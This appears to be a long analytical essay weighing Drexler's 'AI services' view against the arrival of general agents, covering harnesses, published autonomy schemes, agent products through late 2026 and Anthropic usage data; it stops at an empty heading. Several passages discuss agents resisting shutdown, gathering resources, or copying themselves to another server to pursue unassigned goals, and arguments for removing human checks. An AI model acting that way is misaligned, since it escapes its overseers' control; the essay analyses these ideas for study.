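# General Agents or Specialized Task Automation: What Frontier AI Deployment Since 2023 Shows

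## Two descriptions of what AI became

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. This history concerns large language models, which are programs trained on enormous quantities of text to continue a text, then trained further to follow instructions. Since 2023 a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have sold access to a handful of these models. Customers have used the same models for conversation, single steps inside company processes, writing software, and operating a computer for hours. There are two ways to describe the result. One is that general agents are arriving, meaning single systems that take loosely specified goals in many fields and pursue them over long periods, choosing their own steps. The other is that most of this is specialized task automation, meaning AI that delivers a bounded result, for a task and within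 limits that somebody else has set.

Two hypothetical jobs illustrate the contrast. In the first, an insurer's software processes every claim form in the same sequence. It asks a model to extract the policy number, date and amount, then looks up the policy with ordinary code. It then asks the model to compare the damage on the form with what the policy covers, and sends doubtful cases to a clerk. In the second job, a programmer asks a model to rebuild an old program in a newer programming language, then goes home. Overnight, the model chooses its own steps as it reads the old code, writes a first version, runs it, gets errors, and changes its approach several times.

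The same model could do both jobs, so inspecting the model won't show which description fits. The overnight job also has one assigned goal and an end, which makes it a less clear case of a general agent.

### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler made the fullest early case for the automation description while at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Writers on AI risk, above all Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence* (2014), had mostly pictured advanced AI as one mind-like agent acting to maximize some goal. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler proposed starting instead from the tasks AI systems perform for a client, which may be a person or another program. He called each such task a service, and wrote that a typical service delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". An AI service in this sense produces a specified kind of output, uses limited computation and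 data, and finishes within a limited time.

This definition doesn't limit how much the system knows. Drexler's favourite example was translation. A translator turns one text into another and stops, but knowledge of history, psychology or chemistry would improve its translations. So a service could draw on superhuman knowledge of the world and still perform only one bounded task. He added that the behaviour Bostrom feared from a powerful agent, such as gathering resources or protecting itself from shutdown, would only hinder such a service.

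Drexler argued that bounded services could still provide general capability, because general intelligence consists in the ability to develop new abilities, and developing an ability is itself a task. He reasoned that advances in AI will allow people to automate human tasks bit by bit. AI research and development is made up of such tasks, including designing training methods, building tests and searching for better network designs, so advances in AI will speed it up too. In the limit, he argued, there will be a service that builds new services on request. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a workshop that January, Drexler (2019) summarized the point by saying that the "C" of comprehensive services does the work of the "G" in AGI, artificial general intelligence.

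He expected the services to call one another, much as software already does. A high-level service would call narrower ones, and developers could test or replace each part. He also separated learning from doing. Humans have to learn on the job, but a company can collect the experience of thousands of running copies of a system, train an improved version centrally, test it and ship it, so no system needs to modify itself.

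By contrast, what Drexler called an AGI agent is a single opaque system that contains all these abilities, improves itself, and pursues goals in the world. *AI Services (CAIS)*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, describes the agent as carrying out open-ended goals over an unbounded period. Drexler argued that there was little practical reason to build such an agent, not that it was impossible. In his view, buyers want specific services, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, none of which needs every competence at once, and a collection of services could offer whatever the agent could. He thought competition might push people to hand fast, tactical choices to machines. For strategic choices, he thought quality matters more than speed, and a system able to make an excellent decision could equally well suggest one and let a person choose.

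Drexler's prediction was weaker than the headline claim suggests, because he made several concessions. His model includes agents as one class of product, provided that they are stable and have a task. He wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He thought that someone would probably build AGI agents anyway unless others actively prevented it, since many people want to. He also meant the model partly as advice that developers ought to keep building this way. The appearance of AI agents on the market therefore does not refute Drexler, even though general-purpose language models, which he had not foreseen, now power them. Evidence against him would be open-ended agents succeeding in the market because they supply something that bounded ones cannot.

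### The case for unified agents

Within days of the report's release, and after several months of conversations with Drexler, the AI researcher Richard Ngo replied on his blog with *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019). He accepted much of the argument and found it plausible that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do nearly everything. His doubts were about what would happen afterwards. He saw a dilemma, because powerful services would be hard to make safe individually and weak ones would be hard to combine into a system that could compete with a unified agent.

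Much of this rests on the claim that many tasks cannot be cleanly divided into subtasks. Ngo used his own blog post as an example. To write it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise that impression as he wrote, and draw on background knowledge from many areas. It is hard to say where an "understanding" service would stop and an "essay-writing" service would begin. Ngo allowed that a capable system might have parts, but he argued that parts whose roles and connections humans can specify, or even understand, would perform worse than parts that training arranges in whatever way works best.

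Ngo then supposed that the tasks could be split after all. People use mostly the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, one system that has them is cheaper than many separate ones, and cheaper still if it can learn new tasks quickly without retraining. He thought "service" would be the wrong word for such a system.

His other main argument was that once a chief executive cannot improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on another AI's execution of it, the company has a reason to do without the chief executive. The separate systems would then merge into one that decides and acts, perhaps under an instruction as open as maximizing shareholder value. Ngo reported that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and took it more seriously than other threats, but the two disagreed about how likely it was. One could reply on Drexler's behalf that a human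 check on strategy may take very little time when the AI has already done most of the thinking, so removing it would save little. Ngo's argument holds only if the check takes substantial time or adds nothing, and in 2019 neither side could measure whether either was true.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen had already disputed a related idea, the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky's suggestion that advanced AI could remain a "tool", like a map application. A tool calculates the best action and displays it, while an agent also carries it out. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argued that agents would outcompete tools, for an economic reason and a technical one.

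The economic reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about bottlenecks. If a human check takes a fraction *h* of the time needed for each decision, a faster machine can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/*h*. In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, so a faster machine can at most double the system's speed. Keeping the person therefore becomes a greater economic disadvantage as the machine improves. He supported this with the history of "advanced chess", in which humans and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human mainly picked among the program's suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes, even mouse slips, increasingly decided games, and the human's job shrank largely to preparing openings.

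Chess suits this argument well, though, because every game has a result and a team can find out when its human has stopped helping. An insurer whose clerk reviews doubtful claims has no comparable result to check, and may keep the clerk for years without knowing whether the reviews still help. Gwern acknowledged that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing together could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he expected the pressure to adopt them to continue.

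The technical reason is that acting helps a system think. A system that can choose which data to look at, how long to compute, or which experiment to run next will often learn more efficiently. Gwern added a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as the corresponding tool, because it can decline to act. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting is useless, and it leaves out the harm caused by errors made while learning. It therefore describes the best achievable agent and provides little evidence about the agents a company can buy this year.

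Gwern's argument implies that people will individually approve fewer and fewer of an AI's actions, while Ngo's implies that separate services will merge into one system whose goals will broaden. A coding agent that works all night without asking permission is evidence for Gwern's prediction, but not for or against Ngo's. Drexler could still call the agent a service, since it had a task and then stopped. Ngo complained that "service" was a fuzzy concept that made sense for the AI of 2019 but was doubtful for anything much more powerful. That seems right, and it makes Drexler's forecast hard to score, because if every agent with an assigned job counts as a service, hardly any product could count against the forecast.

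### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model by itself takes in text and puts out text, so it cannot open a file or send an email. To make an agent, a developer adds a harness, which is the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and permissions and the loop in which it runs.

The overnight job works roughly as follows. The harness sends the model the programmer's instruction and a description of each available tool, such as tools for reading files, editing files and running commands. The model replies with a request to read a particular file, and the harness reads it and adds the contents to the model's next input. The model might then request an edit, and after that a run of the tests. If the tests fail, the harness adds the error message to the next input. The cycle continues until the model replies with a final answer instead of a request, or until the harness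 reaches a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds. The developer can also have the harness hold certain requests, for example to delete files, until a person approves them. For a computer-use agent, the input includes screenshots, and the requests are for clicks and keystrokes.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) reduce the cycle to planning, acting and observing, and count a system as an agent only if it has this loop. They call the software that runs the loop the "harness" and the software that adds tools and memory the "scaffold", though other writers often use one word for both. When they write that an agent "plans", they mean that it produces outputs people would associate with planning if a human had produced them, and they make no claim about understanding or intent.

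An agent can delegate work to subagents. One run of the model splits off part of the job and writes instructions for it, and the harness starts a second run with those instructions and a fresh memory. The second run returns its result to the first. The user sees one assistant, though a dozen runs of the same model may be working on different files. Whether many bounded runs of this kind can amount to a general agent is a separate question.

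The harness affects performance more than one might expect. When Anthropic's engineers built an agent for a test of software repair, they spent more time improving its tools than its overall instructions. The model kept making mistakes with file paths written relative to the current folder. The engineers changed the tool to accept only full paths, which eliminated the mistakes without any change to the model.

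That story comes from Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 article by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang. The article is also the source of a distinction between workflows and agents that much of the industry now uses. In a workflow, predefined code determines the order in which models and tools run, while in an agent, the model directs its own process and tool use. The programmer Simon Willison had long complained that people say "agent" as if everyone shared their private definition. In a post that same month, also titled *Building effective agents*, he shared the article with his readers and welcomed it for stating a definition and sticking to it.

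The insurer's process is a workflow of the type Anthropic calls prompt chaining, in which each request to the model works on the output of the previous one and ordinary code checks the output in between. Other workflows sort incoming requests and send each kind down its own path, run several requests in parallel and combine the answers, or use one request to critique another's output until it is good enough. The article advised developers to begin with the simplest arrangement that works, which for many applications is a single well-prepared request to a model. Workflows suit well-defined tasks and behave more predictably. Agents suit open-ended problems where the number of steps can't be foreseen, but they cost more and their errors can compound. Anthropic's caution carries some weight because the company earns money when customers use its models more.

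The boundary between workflows and agents is not always clear. Anthropic's list of workflows includes one in which a central model determines how to divide a task and delegates the pieces to other models, which is close to how an agent with subagents operates. Companies also combine the two, for instance by placing an agent at one step of a fixed process. The distinction concerns only what determines the sequence of steps, so an agent in this sense may have a narrow job with a clear end. The number of agents on the market is therefore a poor measure of how many general agents there are.

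### Products from 2023 to late 2026

OpenAI released the chat assistant ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 it opened a programming interface that let other companies' software send text to the model behind ChatGPT and receive a reply. That same month, OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, and Anthropic launched its assistant, Claude. Most early deployment was through chat windows and programming interfaces. Through the programming interfaces, models became steps in processes like the insurer's.

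Agents reached customers about a year and a half later. In October 2024 Anthropic began a public test of a model that could operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, which worked in a web browser. Anthropic introduced a coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI introduced its Codex agent in May. In July OpenAI combined browser control and long research tasks in one ChatGPT agent. In January 2026 Anthropic introduced Cowork, which applied the methods of Claude Code to documents and other office work.

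By the autumn of 2026 the companies were selling agents as the ordinary way to use AI. In September Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* announced that the chat assistant and the office agent were now a single product for individual subscribers, and *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026) announced the same change for large organisations on 23 October. On 29 September OpenAI's *Introducing dots* presented "always-on agents built to handle everything". OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from the same day, described agents with "ongoing responsibilities", which does not fit well with Drexler's bounded times. Three weeks later Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) opened a waiting list for a "proactive agent" to paying subscribers in the United States.

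Taken at face value, these launches favour the general-agent description, but they are advertisements, and other launches from the same weeks favour the description of specialized task automation. The announcement of dots also offered "specialist" versions for organisations. On 10 November Anthropic's *Working with Claude Sheets, Whiteboards, and Interactive Connectors* (2026) announced new products for particular kinds of office work. On 16 November OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* introduced computer-use agents for healthcare software. ChatGPT now has separate areas for chat, work and code. *ChatGPT fica melhor em ler fotos e comparar preços com GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for work and programming on 17 November, and six days later began giving the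 chat area a version of Sol tuned for everyday requests.

Judging by their reported features, OpenAI's Dots come closest to the general-agent description. OpenAI has since extended them from its most expensive individual plan to the cheaper Plus plan. iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers* reports that each one runs on its own virtual computer, draws on the user's past conversations, and can use more than 10,000 plugins to book tables, order groceries, draft emails or watch a page for a price drop. These examples are all small errands. Purchases also need the user's approval. The Insider's *OpenAI запустила ChatGPT Wallet*, a Russian-language report on the payment service for these agents, says the user checks the goods, the total and the card before each purchase, then confirms with a face scan or a fingerprint. OpenAI expects that people will eventually let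 the agent buy without asking, once they have set a spending limit, the permitted categories and a time frame.

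## What would make a deployed system a general agent

The phrase "general agent" covers at least five properties that can vary separately: breadth of competence, length of task, latitude, reach across kinds of work, and pursuit of a goal beyond the assigned task. A system might answer questions in every field but stop after each reply, or work all night but only on code. Each property needs a definition that somebody could check against a real product.

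### Five properties

Breadth of competence is the range of tasks at which a system performs to a chosen standard, so it depends heavily on which standard is chosen. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, compares a system with adults who already have the relevant skill, so a system "competent" at English writing does at least as well as half of fluent, literate adults. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, proposes testing systems on ten mental faculties, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition, and comparing the results with those of a representative sample of adults with a secondary education. A system could outperform most of that sample on these tests and still draft contracts worse than most lawyers.

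Whether a system is competent at a job also depends on the success rate required. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta et al., 2026), from the company Surge AI, tested models on 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated retailer of computer parts. The best model of December 2025 failed about 40% of them, so it would count as competent if the standard were 50% success, but not if it were 90%.

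A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it, regardless of how long the machine takes. A system's time horizon is the length of the longest task it completes at a stated success rate. This horizon is specific to the kind of task used to measure it. Reid and colleagues call software engineering something of an exception, because a program can check the output and errors show up quickly, whereas in law a qualified practitioner has to judge the work. A long horizon in software is therefore weak evidence of a long horizon in law.

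Latitude is how much of the decision-making a person or organisation leaves to the AI in actual use. Usage records can reveal it by showing who wrote the plan, how many actions the system takes between human messages, which actions wait for approval, and how often a person rejects one. If people approve every action without reading it, the system has more latitude than its settings suggest.

A system can run without people and still have little latitude. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that runs in the background all day without supervision, with a calculator as its only tool. The paper classes this agent as high in autonomy and low in agency, which it defines as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. The agent has almost no latitude in the sense used here, because it has almost nothing to decide.

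Reach across kinds of work is how widely customers use a system across occupations and industries. It differs from breadth because customers may ignore most of what a system can do. A model might pass tests in medicine, law and accounting while nine-tenths of its customers use it to fix code. Researchers can measure reach by sorting a sample of real uses by occupation, then calculating task concentration, the share of all usage that falls on the few most common tasks.

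A system pursues a goal beyond its assigned task when it acts towards an end that neither the instructions nor the task requires. One odd action is poor evidence of this, since a confused system also does odd things. Much better evidence would be a system that worked towards the same unrequested end in several unrelated tasks, persisted when somebody put an obstacle in the way, or accepted worse results on its assigned task to reach that end. Burnell and colleagues would class this among "propensities", meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do, which they leave out of their ten faculties.

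An obedient general agent could lack this last property. It would take loose goals from people in many fields, work on them for weeks, and have no other goals. Older definitions of an agent differ on whether it must have an agenda of its own. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists seven of them. One from 1997 has an agent acting "in pursuit of its own agenda", while one from 1999 has agents acting to "meet their design objectives". A system could satisfy the 1999 definition without ever satisfying the 1997 one.

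### How published schemes divide agency

Morris and colleagues rate AI systems by performance, from "emerging" to "superhuman", and by generality, either narrow or general. They rate AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman and narrow, and the ChatGPT of 2023 as emerging and general. A separate scale for autonomy runs from a human doing everything, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as an agent. In their account, better models "unlock" the higher levels of autonomy, but designers and users still choose which level to use.

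Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate four properties from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are, so limited powers in the physical world can rate as high as moderate powers exercised through human intermediaries. Goal complexity runs from no goal, through a single goal and then many subgoals that the system must balance and prioritize, to goals the system generates itself. Generality runs from no ability at any task, through a single task such as one game, to everything people do with their minds.

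Feng and colleagues rate agents on five levels, according to the role left to the user. They illustrate the levels with one request, to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and keep the model, tools and computer the same throughout. At the first level the user is an operator, who plans the research while the agent suggests search terms. A collaborator edits the agent's draft plan and divides up the work. A consultant can comment and ask for changes but can't edit the output directly. The agent contacts an approver mostly when it needs something like a password or a confirmation. An observer receives a finished report and has no control except an off-switch.

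These schemes define autonomy differently. In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of ways to evaluate agents, Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel base their levels on what the system can do, Morris and colleagues on the AI's role, and Feng and colleagues on the user's role. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, since a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action. That seems right, but their proposed test doesn't separate this decision from the agent's competence. In their "assisted evaluation", an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. A user then offers more and more help until the agent reaches a chosen success rate, and the agent's level depends on the least help it needs to get there. An agent might need that help because it's incompetent, or because its developer made it ask. The resulting level is the same either way,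 and even knowing the reason wouldn't tell us how closely customers supervise the agent at work.

Researchers also disagree about generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat it as a matter of degree and object to classifying systems as simply narrow or general. Their finer scale suits coding agents better, since software work involves writing, planning and research but is still only one part of the economy. They also count generality as a component of agency, though they acknowledge that not every definition mentions it. Feng and colleagues leave it out, defining an agent as software containing at least one AI model that operates and acts in some environment.

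The definition of a general agent can determine whether deployed systems qualify before anyone looks at the evidence. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents, includes only systems that are general, can pursue high-level objectives such as "make money", and reach at least Feng and colleagues' collaborator level, so citing it as evidence that deployed agents are general would be circular. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) is stricter about human involvement. It requires a system to deliver finished work with no human intervention at intermediate steps, so a coding agent that asks before deleting files could qualify for the catalogue and still fail this definition. It also requires that the system receive a goal rather than a task, a distinction that is hard to apply because an instruction such as "Rebuild this program in a newer language" could be either.

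Vendors' definitions of an agent can classify the same product differently. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's, under which agents are "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". A fixed process that pays invoices unattended arguably meets that definition but not Anthropic's, which requires the model to direct its own process. Morris and colleagues reserve "AI as an Agent" for full autonomy, and in 2023 they listed autonomous personal assistants as not yet unlocked. Most of what companies now sell as agents would probably belong at a lower level on their scale.

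The largest gap for judging deployment comes from Morris and colleagues' principle that a definition of artificial general intelligence should concern potential rather than deployment. Their reason is sensible, since law or caution might keep a capable system off the market. But tests of potential can't measure latitude or reach, because both exist only in use.

Efficacy matters greatly for safety, but it does little to separate general agents from task automation. Waymo's self-driving car has direct physical effects on the world, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it a 4 for efficacy, but driving is the only task it does.

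### Agents that aren't general, and the reverse

A chess engine is an agent by most of these definitions. It reads the position, chooses a move, sees the reply and chooses again, without human advice during the game. Reid and colleagues accept that chess engines have this loop, which they require of an agent. But Morris and colleagues classify Stockfish, a leading engine, as superhuman but narrow, because it can only play chess.

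A chat model without tools is general but has little agency. It can translate a letter, explain a tax rule and write a poem, but each time it produces text and waits for the next prompt. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) says that ChatGPT alone is not agentic and contrasts it with a system that takes one research question and then finds, filters and summarizes the literature by itself.

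Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings show why adding such properties together would be a mistake. They rate AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, 3 for autonomy, 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality, a total of 7. ChatGPT-3.5 gets 2, 2, 3 and 3, a total of 10. The totals would make ChatGPT-3.5 more of an agent than AlphaGo, even though it waits for each message and AlphaGo plays a whole game unaided. Waymo's car would total 14, above Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at 13, although the car has only one job. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the ratings as profiles instead of adding them up, and warn that a profile can change when the same model gets new tools or a new environment.

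Burnell and colleagues also want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They concede the awkward result that a model seems more intelligent when somebody builds a better harness around it, as if a person became smarter by picking up a calculator. This approach is still the right one for deployment, because customers use the whole system.

Three hypothetical systems show how a system can have some of the five properties without the others. The first is a company's invoice-matching software. A model reads each invoice, ordinary code finds the purchase order, the model checks whether the two match, and the software sends mismatches to a clerk. The second is a chat assistant without tools that anyone can ask about anything. The third is the agent that rebuilds an old program overnight and stops when the tests pass.

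| Property | Invoice pipeline | Chat assistant | Overnight coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of competence | Low: it accepts only invoices | High | Medium: many skills, all set up for software |
| Length of task | Minutes per invoice | Usually minutes per reply | Days of a programmer's work |
| Latitude | Low: it decides one fixed question | Low: the user chooses each next step | High inside the project's files |
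| Reach across kinds of work | Low: accounts only | High | Low: software only |
| Goal beyond the assigned task | None | None | None |

The invoice pipeline has low breadth, but the model inside it may be the same one that runs the chat assistant. The pipeline also has low latitude, because the model can't decide to telephone the supplier or change the order of the steps, although its judgement is final on invoices that match, since no person sees them.

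None of the three is a general agent. Showing that one already exists would require a single deployed system that has the assistant's breadth and carries out tasks as long as the coding agent's. Two separate systems don't meet that requirement, even if both run on one model.

The last row could change with logs from more than one night. If the coding agent copied itself to another server after its tests had passed, and did so again the following week during an unrelated job, it would be pursuing a goal that nobody had assigned. If it only fixed a second bug it came across, it would more likely be interpreting its instructions broadly.

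### What to count

Even if every system is classified correctly, which kind dominates depends on whether we count deployments or some other unit, such as tool calls. Suppose a company has 90 pipelines and 10 coding agents, and each runs once a day. A pipeline makes 5 tool calls per run (each a single use of a tool, such as a search or an edit), and a coding agent makes 500. Agents are then 10% of deployments but make 5,000 of the 5,450 daily tool calls, or about 92%.

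If agents are a fraction *a* of deployments and each makes *r* times as many calls as a pipeline, their share of calls is *ar* / (*ar* + 1 − *a*). When *a* is 10%, agents make half of all calls once *r* reaches 9, which is 45 calls per run if a pipeline makes five. Agents can therefore make most of the calls even when their runs are fairly short and nine in ten deployments are pipelines.

The example also assumes that each system runs once a day. If each pipeline instead handles 1,000 invoices a day, the pipelines make 450,000 calls and the agents' share drops to about 1%, even though no system has been added or become more or less of an agent.

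Counting tokens, the word fragments by which companies commonly measure and price text, has the opposite effect. If the harness sends the whole history back to the model at every step, and each step adds the same amount of text, then the model reads *n*(*n* + 1)/2 times that amount over a run of *n* steps. That is 15 times the amount for a run of 5 steps and 125,250 times for a run of 500. In the once-a-day example, agents would account for about 99.9% of the tokens read. Harnesses that shorten the history would lower this figure, but long runs would still make up a larger share of tokens than of calls.

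Counting users favours chat assistants, since a pipeline may serve a whole company without any employee knowing it contains a model. Hours could mean the machine's running time or the time a person would have needed, and the two can differ greatly. Revenue includes subscriptions that people hardly use. The best unit depends on the question. The number of deployments shows what organisations choose to build, calls and tokens show where computing power is used, and user counts show how many people use the technology directly. A claim that agents "dominate" means little without a unit. Even the 92% in the example wouldn't be evidence for general agents, because every one of those calls belongs to an assigned programming job.

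### Observations that would count against each description

Stating in advance what the general-agent and task-automation descriptions each predict makes a forecast like Drexler's easier to score. The predictions have to be about deployed systems, since both sides can accept that a model is knowledgeable. A system that works on a long task doesn't refute Drexler if a person set the task's limits and the work ended on time.

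The general-agent description also requires the first four properties in one system, so evidence of each from a different product supports it only weakly. It doesn't require the fifth, a goal of the system's own, because a general agent can be obedient. Failing to find such a goal would therefore count only against the strong version of the description, the one Bostrom feared. Finding one would be strong evidence against the automation description, in which services are supposed to stay within their bounds.

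| Property | General agents: prediction | General agents: evidence against | Task automation: prediction | Task automation: evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of competence | One system does well in many fields with the same set-up | Each new field needs its own tools, instructions or training | Systems do well at the jobs people prepared them for, and much worse elsewhere | One unmodified system matches specialized ones in most fields |
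| Length of task | Time horizons grow in most fields, including those where results are hard to check | Horizons stall, or grow only where a program can check the result | Long jobs succeed mainly where people can divide or check them | Systems finish jobs of weeks in law or management that nobody divided for them |
| Latitude | People set looser goals and decide less as models improve | Fixed steps and real approvals persist for years despite better models | Organisations keep the sequence, limits and important decisions in human hands | Organisations routinely hand over consequential work and look only at the outcome |
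| Reach across kinds of work | Long, loosely supervised runs spread across many occupations | Such runs stay concentrated in software | Use concentrates in a few tasks that are easy to specify and check | Such runs become common in most office occupations |
| Goal beyond the assigned task | Only the strong version predicts it: systems pursue lasting aims of their own | Against the strong version only: given time and permission, systems stop when the task ends | Systems stop when the task ends, and stray actions are mistakes in doing it | A system repeatedly pursues the same unassigned end across unrelated tasks |

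## One general model, many narrow uses

Much of the later dispute over Drexler's forecast concerns the difference between what one model can do and what people use it for. His critics point out that one model now does work that seemed, in his forecast, to require thousands of separately trained systems. Supporters of the forecast reply that people still give the model bounded tasks. Both could be true, and usage records from Anthropic and OpenAI allow a partial check on the reply.

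### The objection from foundation models

Many readers took *Reframing Superintelligence* to mean, whether or not Drexler intended it, that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy, with as little computation as the task allowed. Developers would start with the tasks that were cheapest to automate and move on to more expensive ones, so automation would spread gradually over decades.

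OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report appeared, and the industry took a different course. A few companies now train foundation models on a very broad collection of data, and developers can then adapt these models to particular tasks at a small fraction of the original cost. They can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of the task, or just give it a written instruction.

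The objection is mostly about cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that a separate system costs $1 trillion per task, while a general model costs $999 billion plus $1 billion to adapt it to each task. The first task costs $1 trillion either way, but a thousand tasks cost $1,000 trillion with separate systems and about $2 trillion with a general model. Once somebody has paid for the general model, a task is worth automating if it brings in more than $1 billion, rather than more than $1 trillion. Many tasks that would have waited decades therefore become worth automating at about the same time.

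General models arrived gradually, with each generation somewhat more general than the last. Adapting a model to a company can cost far more than adapting it to a task. Anthropic suggested in September 2025 that some firms may first need expensive work on their data and organisation, because a model can't do complex jobs without the right background information.

Foundation models also weaken one of Drexler's safety arguments. He expected developers to test and replace each service separately. If the services are copies of one model with different instructions, they may all share a fault, and a copy that checks another copy's work may miss the same errors.

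### Drexler's reply

Drexler reconsidered his report in 2023 and conceded that developers had not made these systems as he had pictured, with specialized systems providing specialized services. He still thought his account fitted the new situation quite well, because it concerned the services and not the technology behind them. One language model can translate, summarize, answer medical questions or write code, each time in a role somebody has chosen for it. Developers often narrow the model further for that role, which can make it cheaper and more reliable, and Drexler argued that general ability makes this specialization easier.

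In 2019 Drexler had already accepted that a translation service could know chemistry and history, so his argument never required services to be ignorant of everything outside their task.

But the reply does change where a service's limits come from. A system trained only to translate can't send an email, while a general model used for translation doesn't send emails because its instructions don't mention them and its harness includes no tool for sending them. A programmer could remove both limits in an afternoon. Readers of the 2019 report came away thinking that turning a collection of services into an open-ended agent would be a large engineering project of its own. With a foundation model, much of that project is finished before anyone decides whether to build a service or an agent.

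Drexler accepted much of this. He wrote that general agents might be easier to reach than he had thought, and that language models had significantly, though not decisively, undercut his argument that a unified agent would be too complex. He also found it "far from reassuring" that a model able to imitate many kinds of people could act out the worst kinds of agent. But he did not accept that unified agents were worth building, and said he knew of no persuasive argument that they would be more valuable than systems made of task-focused parts.

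I think the reply saves the view by changing it. In 2019 the view was partly a forecast about what developers would build, but by 2023 it was mostly a claim about how people would use the resulting models. No fact about a model's breadth can refute that claim.

### What customers use Claude for

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how customers use Claude, has some of the most detailed public figures. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled one million conversations from its chat assistant, Claude.ai, and one million records from its programming interface (API), all from the week of 13 to 20 November 2025. It then used Claude to match the samples to job tasks in O*NET, a database of occupations that the US Department of Labor supports. Anthropic used its own model to classify data about a product it sells, and it describes its newer measures as right in direction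 but not exact.

More than 3,000 different work tasks appeared in Claude.ai conversations. The ten most common made up 24% of those conversations, while the ten most common API tasks made up 32% of API records. Fixing software errors was the most common task on both, at 6% of conversations and about a tenth of API records.

Customers use Claude for almost every kind of office task, but for most kinds only rarely. The ten most common tasks made up 24% of conversations. If people used Claude equally often for 3,000 tasks, any ten would make up about 0.3%, so the actual share is about 70 times higher. The other three-quarters of conversations were spread over the remaining tasks, an average of about 250 conversations per task in a sample of a million.

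These percentages also depend on how finely O*NET divides each occupation. If it listed five kinds of debugging instead of one, the top-ten share would fall even if customers' usage stayed the same. The shares for broad occupational groups depend less on these divisions. Computer and mathematical work made up 34% of Claude.ai conversations and 46% of API records in November, but those occupations make up 4% of US employment, according to the June edition of Anthropic (2026).

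| Sample | Top ten tasks, Claude.ai | Top ten tasks, API |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 21% | No figure |
| August 2025 | 23% | 28% |
| November 2025 | 24% | 32% |
| February 2026 | 19% | 33% |

The February figures come from the March 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026), which again sampled a million conversations and a million API records. Anthropic attributes the fall on Claude.ai partly to some programmers moving from the chat window to Claude Code, whose traffic appears in the API sample. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up and asked about sports results, product comparisons and home repairs. Nearly all the work tasks in the sample had appeared in earlier ones, so the fall doesn't seem to reflect a spread into new kinds of work.

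The API figures fit the task-automation description better. Office and administrative work, such as sorting emails, processing documents and scheduling, rose three percentage points between August and November, to 13% of records. Sales work, such as researching possible customers and drafting emails to them, at least doubled its share between November and February, as did watching financial markets and proposing trades. A company can specify most of these tasks in advance, much as the insurer did with its claim forms.

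Claude Code complicates this reading because it splits a programming job into many small API calls, and Anthropic's method labels each call separately. The overnight job of rebuilding an old program could appear as hundreds of records under several headings, such as reading documentation, correcting errors and writing tests. None of the records would show that one system had chosen the whole sequence. The top-ten share in the API is therefore weak evidence of how much of the traffic comes from agents.

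Anthropic also found, across all its samples up to November, that Claude had been used for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of occupations, up from 36% in earlier work. The figure barely changed in February. The measure is generous because a task counts once it appears in a handful of conversations, whether or not anyone in the occupation has changed how they work.

Weighting tasks by how much time workers spend on them and how often Claude succeeds changes the ranking of jobs. Only two of data entry workers' nine tasks appear in the records, but one of them, reading and entering data from documents, takes up most of their day, and Claude does it well. Claude covers half of a microbiologist's tasks, but not the laboratory work that takes the most time. A narrow service can therefore do more of one job than a much broader assistant does of another.

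### What people use ChatGPT for

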